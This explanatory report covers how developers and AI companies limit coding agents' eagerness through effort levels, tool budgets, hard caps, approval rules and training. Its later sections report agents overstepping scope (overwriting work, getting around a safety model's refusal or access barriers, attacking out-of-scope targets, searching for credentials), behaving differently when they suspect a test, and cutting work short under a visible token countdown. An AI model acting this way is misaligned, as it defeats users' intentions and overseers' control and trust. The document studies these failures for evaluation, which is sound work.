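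One advantage of named levels for agents is that, unlike a thinking budget, they don't require someone to guess how hard a task is before the model has read any files. A failing login test could come from a one-line mistake or from a fault that appears only when two servers' clocks differ. With a level, the model judges the difficulty itself and can revise that judgment as results come in. A thinking budget also doesn't control how many files the agent reads.

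However, developers lost a way to calculate maximum cost when effort levels replaced token budgets. A budget of 8,000 tokens is the same quantity on any model, so a finance team can work out the most it will cost, which it can't do for "medium". Developers who need a guaranteed ceiling have to add a hard cap on output, which can cut the model off in the middle of a response.

### Why the same level means different work on different models

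The same effort level can produce different amounts of work in different models. Anthropic warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 thinks a different amount at a given level than Sonnet 5 did. It rates Sonnet 5 at medium as comparable to Sonnet 4.6 at high, and says Fable 5 at its lower levels often outperforms earlier models at xhigh.

OpenAI's reasoning effort levels have also changed between models. According to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-5.5 gets strong results with fewer reasoning tokens than its predecessors at the same effort level. For developers moving to GPT-5.6, OpenAI suggested keeping their old level as a baseline and comparing it with the level below.

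This is partly because a more capable model needs less work to reach the same result. If it recognizes a time-zone mistake from the error message, more searching adds little to its chance of success, so it should stop sooner at every effort level. Companies also adjust how strictly a model follows the setting. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 follows effort levels more strictly than Opus 4.6 did, especially at low and medium.

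Defaults also change between models, which affects developers who never set a level. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so the same request with no effort value runs one level lower on the newer model. GPT-5.2 defaulted to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, and GPT-5.5 defaults to medium. An agent moved from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 without an effort setting would have started reasoning before it answered.

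Companies don't use a common scale either. "High" is the top level on Gemini 4 Argon, but Fable 5.2 has two levels above it. A developer comparing vendors learns little from running both models at "high" and should compare what each achieves for the same money or time.

### Changing effort during a conversation

An agent may need more effort for one part of a job than for the rest. After it explains the login failure, the user might reply "go ahead and fix it, and check the other places that compare times". A developer could raise the effort for that longer task and lower it again for routine follow-up questions.

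Developers can change the effort level by sending a different one with the next request, but this can be expensive. Agents process a growing prompt on every pass, so vendors keep a processed copy of its unchanged beginning in a prompt cache and charge much less for reusing it. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6 Astra and $1 for cached input. At 200,000 tokens, the input for the next pass costs about 20 cents with the cache and at least $2 without it. On Claude, changing the effort value for the whole request can invalidate some or all of the cache.

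OpenAI and Anthropic now let developers change the effort level during a conversation without losing the prompt cache. With OpenAI's supported GPT-6 and later models, developers keep the original effort value and insert an update before the user's next message. The new level applies until another update replaces it. With Anthropic's newer models, developers change the level with a system message inside the conversation. Both methods leave the earlier part of the prompt unchanged, so the cache still works.

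With OpenAI's method, the effort field in the response still shows the value from the original request after an update has changed the level. A team that relies on this field for its records could conclude that an agent did all its work at low effort when half of it ran at high effort.

### How to run an effort sweep

Because effort levels differ between models, Anthropic recommends running an effort sweep on each new model, trying the same tasks at several levels. It also describes a simple version for ordinary users, who run a regular task at the default level and note how long it took, how complete the answer was and how much they had to revise. They then repeat the task one level lower and compare the results across three types of task.

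A developer whose agent can change files needs a more careful procedure:

1. Collect a fixed set of tasks from real use. Include questions that call for no edits, small fixes and longer jobs, and save the starting files so that every run begins from the same state.
2. For each task, write down what counts as success and what the agent may change. If the agent stops to ask for permission it already has, count the run as a failure.
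3. Keep the model, system prompt and tools the same throughout. Set any cap on output well above what the agent should need, or a run that hit the cap could look like the effect of a level.
4. Run each task several times at each level, since an agent can take a different route every time. If that costs too much, start with the current level and the ones next to it.
5. Record success, cost and unrequested changes separately. Cost includes tokens, tool calls and the time a user spends waiting.
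6. Choose the lowest level at which success holds up and unrequested changes stay acceptable. If the answer differs by type of task, use more than one level.

The separate score for unrequested changes is easy to leave out. OpenAI advises comparing models on accuracy, token use and waiting time, which measure only success and the resources used. On those measures, the agent that rewrote the login module would look slow and use many tokens, but it would still count as successful because the test passed. Anthropic, however, lists work that goes beyond the request among the signs of too much effort.

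To score these changes, a reviewer can compare the agent's edits with the list from step 2. The test Goel and colleagues used can flag suspicious code, but a person still has to judge the doubtful cases.

Suppose a team runs 40 tasks once each and gets these invented results:

| Effort | Tasks completed | Average cost | Tasks with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 29 | $0.20 | 1 |
| medium | 35 | $0.45 | 2 |
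| high | 36 | $0.90 | 6 |

High effort succeeded on one more task than medium, but with 40 tasks, chance can easily move the count by two or three, so the extra success doesn't justify paying twice as much. The rise from two to six tasks with unrequested changes is more worrying, though it could also be chance. The team should repeat the runs at medium and high before attributing the rise to the effort level, and use medium in the meantime.

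The team should also read some of the bad runs. OpenAI warns that higher effort can lead to unnecessary searching or worse output when a task has conflicting instructions, weak stopping criteria or open-ended access to tools. If four of the six agents at high effort changed extra files because the prompt never defined a finished fix, the team should repair the prompt and run the sweep again, since the best effort level may change with the new wording.

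## The case for limiting agents with tool budgets and stopping rules

After an effort sweep, a team knows roughly what its agent costs per task on average, but a difficult task can still cost many times more. A limit, such as ten tool calls or two dollars, caps what each task can use, provided that software enforces it.

### Why developers want a limit they can count

A limit of ten tool calls is easy to check because the harness records each call, and even a manager who has never read a system prompt can read that record. Two reviewers can disagree about whether an agent was "reasonably thorough".

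Software can also enforce a numeric limit on tool calls. If the harness counts the calls and blocks any beyond the limit, the limit holds even if the model misreads it or loses track of it during a long task. Prompt wording and effort levels can't guarantee that.

Limits matter most when nobody is watching the agent. Avilla (2026) points out in *Budgets*, a worked example that Anthropic publishes for developers, that an unattended agent has no natural point at which it stops spending. It can fetch another hundred pages for a research task, and the owner learns of the cost only when the invoice arrives.

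Developers can limit an agent's tokens, money, time or tool calls. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and two universities, uses a limit on tool calls. The number of calls determines how much outside information an agent can collect, and it is often impractical to predict how many tokens a multi-step task will need.

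### How cost grows with the number of calls

An agent's bill rises faster than its number of calls, because the model rereads the whole prompt on every pass through the loop. Suppose the prompt starts at 10,000 tokens, and each pass makes one tool call that adds 2,000 more. The first pass reads 10,000 tokens, the second reads 12,000 and the tenth reads 28,000. For n calls, the total is:

> input tokens = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n(n − 1)/2

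The model therefore reads 190,000 tokens over ten calls and 1.96 million over forty. The costs below use OpenAI's prices for GPT-6 Astra, which are $10 per million new input tokens and $1 per million cached ones. The last column assumes the cache always works and ignores any charge for writing to it.

| Calls | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 190,000 | $1.90 | $0.44 |
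| 20 | 580,000 | $5.80 | $1.01 |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $19.60 | $2.75 |

A forty-call run costs about ten times as much as a ten-call run without caching, and about six times as much with it. The last 30 calls account for 90% of the tokens in the forty-call run. If most of a team's tasks finish within ten calls, a cap of twenty would not affect those tasks and would still sharply reduce the largest bills.

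An agent can also make several tool calls in one round, and the model then processes the prompt again only once for all of them. A limit on rounds therefore corresponds more closely to the cost than a limit on individual calls.

### Stopping criteria in the prompt

The least strict kind of limit doesn't set a number of calls. For example, the GPT-5 guide lets the agent stop searching and start on the work itself once most of the top results agree. An easy question might take only one search, while a harder one can take as many as necessary.

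OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* calls rules of this kind "retrieval budgets". Its sample prompt for ordinary questions has the model start with one broad search and answer from the results if they support the main point. The model may search again if:

- the results don't answer the core question, or a required fact is missing
- the user asked for a comparison or a complete list
- the model has to read a particular document
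- the answer would otherwise contain an important claim without support.

The agent is not allowed to search again to improve its phrasing or add examples. The same guide says to use the fewest useful rounds of tool use, but to put correctness ahead of saving a round.

These criteria adapt to the task because the model decides when it has met them, but the model can decide wrongly. Search results can agree and still be misleading. In the login example, most results for "session expired" might point to a page of old documentation, and the agent could stop there without opening the code. No software would detect the mistake, since the agent did what the prompt asked.

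### A stated maximum

In the stricter version of their context-gathering prompt, Kotha and colleagues set "an absolute maximum of 2 tool calls". An agent that thinks it needs more time should report its latest findings and open questions, and continue only if the user agrees. Otherwise, the prompt allows it to give an imperfect answer.

The agent in the login example could use its two calls to run the test and open the login module. It would find the faulty comparison but have no call left to rerun the test in UTC. It should then name that line as the likely cause, say that it hasn't confirmed this, and offer to check. That is a decent answer to a quick question, but the same cap would be too low for the "Fix the failing tests" session, which took five calls.

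Specifying a number of tool calls can also make an agent do more. PromptHub's *How to get better outputs from GPT-5* quotes Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 4, which set a range of 2 to 20 tool calls for research questions and a minimum of five for complex ones.

Models often go over a stated budget. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave several open-weight models a budget and a price for each tool call. Most made fewer calls as the price rose, but they still systematically exceeded their budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept closest to the budget, while Gemma frequently exceeded it even when each call cost more than $50.

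Showing an agent its costs helps, but the agent can still overspend. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents that received cost feedback completed more tasks, but GPT-4.1 mini still exceeded its budget on 32.8% of tasks. The paper's method, which plans tool use ahead and strictly keeps to the budget, completed the most tasks. The models tested were small or fairly old, and current ones may well track their spending better. Even so, a developer who can't afford an overrun shouldn't rely on a budget stated in the prompt.

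### Showing the agent what it has left

A model might exceed its tool budget because it doesn't keep count of its calls, or stop early because it lacks information about how many remain. Liu and colleagues found the second problem in a standard agent that searched the web and opened pages. They tested it on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent browsing. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100. The higher limit made little difference because the agent usually stopped after concluding that it had an answer or was stuck.

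Their remedy, Budget Tracker, has two parts. At the start, the model receives advice for different stages of the budget:

| Budget remaining | Searches at a time | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 varied ones | up to 2 or 3 | explore broadly |
| 30 to 70% | 2 or 3 precise ones | 1 or 2 | settle the main uncertainties |
| 10 to 30% | 1 focused one | at most 1 | check one critical fact or finish |
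| under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | avoid the tool that has run out |

After each tool result, the harness adds a short note with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The method needs no training.

With a limit of 100 calls per tool, the tracker raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 14.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 12.2% to 14.0%. With a limit of 10, Gemini with the tracker scored 12.8%, about the same as it did without the tracker at a limit of 100, and cost 31% less.

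That saving comes from comparing agents with different limits. When both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker scored higher (12.8% against 10.3%) but also cost more (6.8 cents per question against 5.2). It searched slightly more and opened nearly twice as many pages, so its higher score came partly from using more of its budget.

Coding agents gained much more from the tracker under a tight cap. With a limit of 50 tool calls, Gemini 3 Flash solved 36.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, without the tracker and 55.4% with it. Both versions used about 46 calls on average. With a limit of 70, the tracker raised the score from 63.0% to 70.0%. A likely explanation is that many agents without the tracker were still working when the harness cut them off, whereas agents with it could finish a fix in time.

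In three models on four sets of questions, *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) found that controlling how agents used their budget helped mainly when the budget was tight, and that a larger budget didn't always improve the answers.

### An agent that plans around its budget

Liu and colleagues also built a more elaborate system called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling). It works as follows:

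1. The agent divides the clues in a question into those that can turn up candidates and those that can check a candidate. It then writes a branching plan.
2. On each pass, the harness adds the remaining budget to the prompt. The model updates the plan and either calls a tool, which raises that tool's count, or proposes an answer.
3. A verification step compares a proposed answer with every clue and marks each one as satisfied, contradicted or impossible to verify.
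4. If every clue fits, the system saves the answer and starts a fresh attempt. If a few clues are still open but the approach looks promising and the budget allows, the agent continues. Otherwise it writes a summary of what went wrong and tries another approach.
5. When the budget for any tool runs out, the loop ends. Another model picks the best of the saved answers, or the system returns the last candidate if it saved none.

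With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 for each tool, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Test | Standard agent | With Budget Tracker | With BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 12.6 | 14.6 | 24.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions in Chinese) | 31.5 | 32.9 | 46.0 |
| HLE-Search (200 exam questions that require searching) | 20.5 | 21.8 | 27.0 |

All three agents had the same allowance but used different amounts of it. On BrowseComp, BATS made 87 searches and opened 14 pages per question, at a cost of about $1.10, compared with about 10 cents for the standard agent.

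For a fairer comparison, the researchers ran the standard agent many times and took its most common answer. BATS still did better for the same money. On the Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer got more than 37% right for about 23 cents per question, while repeated runs of the standard agent needed over 50 cents to do about as well.

BATS is designed to use up its budget, which suits hard research questions. On BrowseComp, its accuracy fell from 24.6% to 18.7% when it stopped at the first verified answer, so the extra attempts were useful. On the login test, further attempts would be a waste once a run in UTC had confirmed the cause.

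### How well agents estimate what they need

An agent that can see its remaining budget still has to estimate whether it will be enough. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well five models do this in four settings: box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. They recorded each agent working without a budget, then replayed the recording turn by turn and asked the same model either to give a range for the resources it still needed or to say that the task was impossible.

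In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated how much more budget they needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted that they could succeed more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually predicted failure only in the last fifth of the run.

More capable agents weren't reliably better at estimating the remaining cost. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of the software problems, but its estimated range contained the true remaining cost only 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8% and gave a correct range 44.3% of the time.

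The estimates were still good enough for a simple stopping rule. When the researchers ended runs that the model had declared impossible, they saved 28 to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. The rule also ended some runs that would have succeeded, which lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That is a good trade when failures are frequent and use many tokens, unless each lost success is worth more than the tokens saved.

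Agents also have to judge which actions are worth their price. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) puts a price on each action, gives the agent a budget, and counts it as a mistake to spend more than necessary or too little to get a good answer. A good agent relies on cheap evidence when it is enough, pays for better evidence when it isn't, and stops if no answer can be found.

*AllocBench* (2026) examined the longer-term choice of whether an agent should spend some of its budget building a reusable tool so that later tasks use less. Leading models could divide a budget sensibly in an abstract exercise but failed when they had to decide whether to build the tool. Training on the abstract exercise didn't necessarily help them with that decision.

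### Task budgets and the countdown effect

*Task budgets* describes a feature of Anthropic's service that lets a developer set a total number of tokens for the whole agent loop. Claude sees a countdown of the remaining tokens as it thinks, calls tools and reads the results. It uses the countdown to prioritize its work and finish in an orderly way, for example by summarizing its findings before the budget runs out.

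The budget is "a soft hint, not a hard cap". Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. Anthropic also suggests setting a limit on output tokens, which its software enforces.

The countdown counts each token only once, so it doesn't match the bill. A finance team that wants a limit in dollars needs a different control. In Anthropic's example of a three-step security review, the harness resends the growing conversation at every step, but the agent uses only 19,000 tokens of its 100,000-token budget. In the forty-call example above, the countdown would fall by about 80,000 tokens while the model read 1.96 million.

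If a task budget is clearly too small, Claude may refuse the task, sharply reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. Anthropic's example is a budget of 20,000 tokens, the lowest it accepts, for a coding job that takes several hours. It advises developers to first measure how many tokens a sample of tasks uses without a budget, then start near the 99th percentile, which about one task in a hundred would have exceeded.

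A countdown can cause similar problems when there is plenty of room left. Anthropic reports that in very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarize and hand off the work, or cuts back its planned work. This happens most often when the harness shows the model how many tokens remain in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic advises hiding the count. If the harness has to show it, the developer can add a line telling the model that it has ample room and shouldn't stop because of context limits.

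This advice seems to conflict with task budgets, which deliberately show the same model a countdown. The difference is probably that developers who set a task budget want the model to economize, while those whose harness happens to display the context window usually don't. But the model gets a falling number in both cases, so developers who set a task budget should check that the agent isn't dropping parts of the job.

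Budget Tracker had the opposite effect on Gemini, which did more work when it could see its remaining budget. The wording may explain part of this, because Google's note reminds the model to make the best use of the available resources, and its opening advice recommends broad exploration while the budget is high. A bare countdown includes no such encouragement. Anthropic describes the effect on Fable 5 as rare and gives no rate, so the effect isn't a strong argument against showing a count, but it is a good reason to test one first.

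### Hard caps on tokens, turns, calls and money

A hard cap works even if the model pays no attention to it, but the agent may be in the middle of something when it takes effect. What the user gets then depends on the kind of cap:

| Cap | What it counts | What happens when the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Output limit (Anthropic) | tokens the model writes in one request | the response breaks off |
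| Turn limit (Anthropic) | rounds of tool use | the run ends with an error and no final answer |
| Tool-call limit (OpenAI) | calls to OpenAI's built-in tools in one response | the service ignores further calls |
| Session budget (Avilla) | the model's cost at list prices, including any helper agents | the session pauses and keeps its files and conversation |

Stopping an agent with an error can waste a lot of work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer describes an agent that hit its turn limit while calling tools. The programmer couldn't retrieve a final answer or the last tool result, although the agent seemed to have completed part of the job. Anthropic's software also returns no answer at the turn limit, but it returns a session number that the developer can use to resume the work under a higher limit.

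Avilla demonstrates a gentler cap, which pauses the agent and lets it resume if the budget is raised. An agent had to write a brief on a software market and keep researching until it was confident that the brief was complete. Avilla set the session budget at 10 cents. After 14 seconds and 11 tool calls, the agent had spent 12 cents and hadn't written anything to the user. It went over budget because the platform checks the total between requests and lets the current request finish. When Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent continued from where it had paused and finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83.

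The 10-cent cap was far too low for that job, but it wasted nothing because the agent could resume. A cap that pauses the run is therefore better than one that ends it, at least when somebody is available to decide whether to pay for more. An agent that pauses overnight may sit idle until someone responds.

Developers should also check that a cap covers everything they expect it to. In *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, a developer reports setting OpenAI's tool-call limit to 5 for a research model and often seeing more than 100 searches. This is one person's account and concerns older models. Docker, whose software can run agents with a spending limit, documents some gaps in that limit. Helper sessions share the main agent's budget, but restarting the server resets the count to zero, and work the agent passes to an outside harness isn't counted. A developer can find such gaps by setting a very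 low cap, as Avilla did, and checking that the agent stops.

Hard caps work best together with a visible count, as the SWE-bench results suggest.

### Required approval

Approval rules limit which actions an agent may take on its own, regardless of how many calls it has left. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a customer service agent has a tool for canceling orders that the developer has marked as needing approval. The model can still call the tool, but the harness then pauses the run until a person approves or rejects the call.

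OpenAI's *Running agents* groups turn limits with failures such as tool errors, but treats a wait for approval as an expected pause. Once a person has approved or rejected the action, the run should resume from its saved state instead of starting again.

Anthropic lets developers choose how much approval its agents need. In "plan" mode, the agent can explore the project but needs approval for every file edit. Another mode approves edits and common file commands automatically, while other shell commands still follow the developer's permission rules. A mode for agents that run without a person blocks every tool the developer hasn't approved in advance. In an automatic mode, a separate model decides whether to grant permission.

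Plan mode would suit the login question well. The agent could read the login module and find the faulty comparison, and if it tried to fix the line, the user would see the proposed edit before it reached the file. Unlike the system prompt's instruction not to edit, this would work even if the model misread the question as a request for a fix.

Approving an agent's actions takes time and attention. An agent that needs permission for every command can't finish anything while the user is away, and a user who has approved dozens of harmless commands will probably not read the next one very carefully. Developers get more protection from approval if they require it only for a few actions that are hard to undo.

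### What a budget cannot prevent

A budget limits how much an agent does, but a harmful action may take only one call. One command deletes the irreplaceable backup in Qu and colleagues' folder-tidying task, and one command changes the shared test machine's time zone in the login example. Each fits within the GPT-5 guide's two-call limit and costs a fraction of a cent.

A tight budget could even make such a mistake more likely. A careful agent needs extra calls to open the backup, see what it contains and check whether another copy exists. If the developer cuts the limit from ten calls to two, the agent can't make all of these checks, but a careless agent that skips them can still delete the file.

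## The case for setting eagerness in training

Whether an agent checks an old-looking backup or just deletes it depends largely on how its model tends to act without instructions. The company that trains the model sets that tendency in training, before any developer writes a prompt or chooses a tool budget.

### The gaps that prompts leave

Most people who use an agent never write a system prompt for it. They type a question like "why does the login test fail?" and expect the agent to behave sensibly.

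Even a good system prompt leaves out most situations. The login prompt doesn't mention using a password the agent finds in a configuration file, or copying the project to an outside service to test it. A developer could add both, but the agent would eventually meet another situation the prompt doesn't cover. Each new prohibition could also conflict with other instructions in the prompt.

A lot therefore depends on how a model treats actions that nobody has mentioned. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its safety tests on that model family, attributes misbehavior in coding agents partly to eagerness to finish and partly to reading instructions too permissively. The agents assume they may do anything not explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. Developers can only add prohibitions to the prompt one at a time, while training can change the assumption.

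Training can also replace cautionary prompts. OpenAI used to add prompts that kept its coding agents from overwriting a user's work. It trained the GPT-5.6 models to avoid this without those prompts, so that they could also work more independently. OpenAI tests this by placing a user's changes in a project and then giving the agent a difficult task there. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the family, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites alone, but matched it on finishing the task with the user's changes intact. If GPT-5.5 was tested with its usual cautionary prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well without one.

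### How a company could train a default

Companies publish little about how they score behavior in training, so the numbers here are invented. The formula in the discussion of reasoning effort charged the model only for tokens. A trainer who wants to discourage overreach can add another charge:

> score = success − price × tokens − penalty × unrequested changes

Suppose the penalty is 0.4 for each unrequested change and the user writes "fix the login test". An agent that only corrects the faulty comparison scores 1, minus a small deduction for the tokens it uses. An agent that also replaces the date library and edits a settings file scores at most 0.2, even though the test passes in both cases. Over many tasks like this, the model should learn to leave out the extra changes.

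The trainer first has to know which changes the user requested. A person can list them for each task, or another model can compare the edits with the request. Both can make mistakes, which affect what the model learns. For example, if the user asks for a login bug to be fixed and the grader penalizes every edit outside the login module, the model may learn to leave a fix incomplete when the same bug has to be corrected in three files. The training set therefore needs some tasks that call for wide changes.

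Teaching a model when to ask requires a different kind of task, with a missing detail that a simulated user can supply. Suppose a correct result scores 1, a wrong guess scores 0 and each question subtracts 0.1. Asking one question and then getting the result right scores 0.9, so guessing is better only if the model is more than 90% sure.

Now suppose a wrong guess would delete something irreplaceable and scores −5. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.7 by guessing, which is less than it would score by asking. Guessing would score higher only if the model were more than about 98% sure. The model therefore learns to ask more readily before irreversible actions, even though the trainer hasn't written a rule about them.

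The model's behavior depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. With a penalty of 0.01, the model should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure, even about the name of a variable. With a penalty of 0.5, it should go ahead whenever it is more than 50% sure. A company that misjudges the penalty will release a model that asks either too often or too rarely.

Penalties teach a model only about situations that resemble its training tasks. To cover more situations, companies also train models on a written specification. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this training for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra worked through a large and varied set of examples of how the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, applies in real situations. Other training covered particular difficulties, including what common sense looks like for an agent. OpenAI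 wanted Astra's judgment to carry over to new situations, so it made changes at every stage of training, from the mix of text in the first phase to the grading of the model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

Developers also need to be able to change the default. For that, a trainer can pair one request with several system prompts and grade each attempt by what its prompt calls for. For "why does the login test fail?", the pairs might look like this:

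| System prompt | Behavior that earns full marks |
|---|---|
| none | finds the cause, explains it and edits nothing |
| "Fix the causes of failing tests as you find them." | finds the cause, corrects that line and reports |
| "Ask before running any command." | asks before running the test |

A model trained on only the first row might learn never to edit after a "why" question, regardless of the developer's instructions. With all three rows, it can learn a default and also learn to drop it when the developer's instructions call for something else.

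OpenAI does something similar with confirmations when a model operates a computer. It trained GPT-5.6 to follow both a platform-wide policy for high-risk actions and a policy that the developer supplies. The model learns to follow a confirmation policy in training, but the policy itself is text in the prompt, so OpenAI can correct it quickly if a problem turns up, and a developer can adapt it to one product.

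### What the specifications ask for when instructions run out

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The document now has five values. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and the others are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. People's instructions are normally the best evidence of what they value.

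If the instructions don't settle a question, the model has to infer what the person would want. OpenAI removed much of its detailed guidance on style and argues that more capable models need judgment for such cases. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles. Astra came out before this revision, so its behavior reflects the earlier guidance.

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic also favors judgment over detailed rules. It wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but doesn't necessarily have to fix them.

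The constitution also covers long tasks that an agent does alone, where waiting for a person can waste a lot of time. Claude should look for ways to avoid the wait, such as posing a question and continuing with other work, or making choices that are easy to see and reverse. It should be especially careful just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, the later stages of training aimed to make the model behave in line with the constitution.

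On the login question, both documents seem to favor having the agent explain the cause, offer the one-line fix and mention that the password-reset code has the same mistake. Neither document contains a rule about login tests. Training on judgment can cover cases that nobody foresaw, but a developer can't look up what the model will do and can only find out by testing it.

### How much training has changed behavior

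Training can make a model more eager than its developer intended. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. It sometimes cleaned up resources the user hadn't named, or used access the user hadn't granted. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the longest bar in OpenAI's chart of serious misbehavior represents about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees. At that rate, a company that gives its agents a thousand tasks a week would see two or three cases of that one kind of misbehavior every week.

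Over-eagerness probably comes from the tasks a company trains on and how it scores them. A model that practices on long, hard problems learns to push past obstacles, and if its score depends on finishing, it loses little or nothing by making unrequested changes along the way. In the launch announcement for Kimi K3, the Chinese company Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among the model's limitations and attributes it to training that emphasized long, challenging tasks (Kimi, 2026). When K3 meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request, it may make unexpected decisions for the user. OpenAI similarly suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol overreaches partly because it is more persistent than GPT-5.5 at the highest effort levels.

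Two months later, OpenAI released Astra, which did much better on tests of whether a model respects restrictions. All of the following results are for the highest effort level:

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has just refused a command as unsafe | retrying a similar command or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| The agent meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error | looking for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
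| A very hard security exercise has a shortcut outside the assigned target | attacking the shortcut | 55.4% | 0% |

OpenAI gives 48% for Sol on the last test in its launch announcement, and still 0% for Astra.

A trained default is useful only if it carries over to situations the trainers didn't prepare for, such as these tests. OpenAI built the first two after Astra finished training. It developed the third after a security incident involving its own agents, and didn't create training tasks to imitate it. Training did penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they came up in other tasks, and that training seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar shortcut.

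Another test allows a rough comparison between training and written instructions. OpenAI put its models in realistic workplace software, such as email, sales and project management programs. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a written confirmation policy that told them when to stop for approval, and counted how often something went wrong:

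| Model | Without the written policy | With the written policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Astra without the policy did better than Sol with it. The policy prevented more than half of Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra's overall failure rate. It did reduce Astra's rate of unauthorized transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, so a developer whose agent can make purchases should keep the policy even with the better-trained model.

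Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of training a model to stay in scope, because Astra is also more capable and may be better at telling two similar files apart. A cleaner experiment would compare two copies of one model, only one of which had the scope training.

OpenAI also tested Claude models on computer tasks it had selected to provoke misbehavior, using the same simple harness for every model. Astra failed on 2.4% of the tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 9.5%, Claude Opus 5 on 11.5%, Fable 5 on 18.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 22.0%. The ranking deserves some caution because OpenAI chose the tasks and its own newest model came first. This is less of a concern when comparing Fable 5 with Fable 5.1, which failed about half as often.

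Anthropic's own tests show a similar fall over a longer period. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, gives failure rates from a test of destructive actions. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 25.0% of the time, Opus 4.6 failed 8.2% and Mythos Preview failed 0.8%. But in its wider tests of behavior, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview.

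### Where trained models still overreach

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to do what a user asked. Researchers who examined the model's internal workings during these actions found signs that it was aware of overstepping. If it was, explaining the boundary more clearly may not be enough. Training would also have to score finishing a task this way lower than leaving it unfinished.

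Astra overreaches too. To estimate how often, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and replayed them:

1. It kept each conversation up to the final turn exactly as it had been.
2. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a new final turn, while another model simulated the results of their tool calls.
3. A monitoring model rated any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to.

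Astra had 34 level 3 cases and Sol had 73, and neither had any at level 4. Milder misbehavior, such as overstating how certain a result was, occurred in 13.62% of Astra's tasks and 19.46% of Sol's. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did. In the remaining serious cases, Astra typically did what the user had asked for but went too far, for example by giving an automated helper broader permissions than the job needed.

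A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute is harder to reconcile with the case for training, because it shows how Astra behaves when its instructions don't mention something. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra acted against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it.

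The trained default failed in about 12% of runs in which the instructions left a gap, and clearer wording prevented nearly all of those failures. In a subset of runs likely to lead Astra out of scope, it considered the limits of the task every time but often crossed them anyway. It often tried to ask for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages.

The exercises were deliberately difficult, and Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so the 12% isn't an estimate of what it would do in ordinary work. It might behave better if it believed real people would be affected, and the institute is still studying this.

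The same doubt applies to the good results, because a model may also behave better when it suspects a test. In OpenAI's replay of employee tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, and Sol's in 2.8%. Excluding cases where either model showed this awareness didn't shrink Astra's advantage, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in about half of Astra's samples at the highest effort level. It concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its tests weren't substantial evidence in either direction.

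### When the correction goes too far

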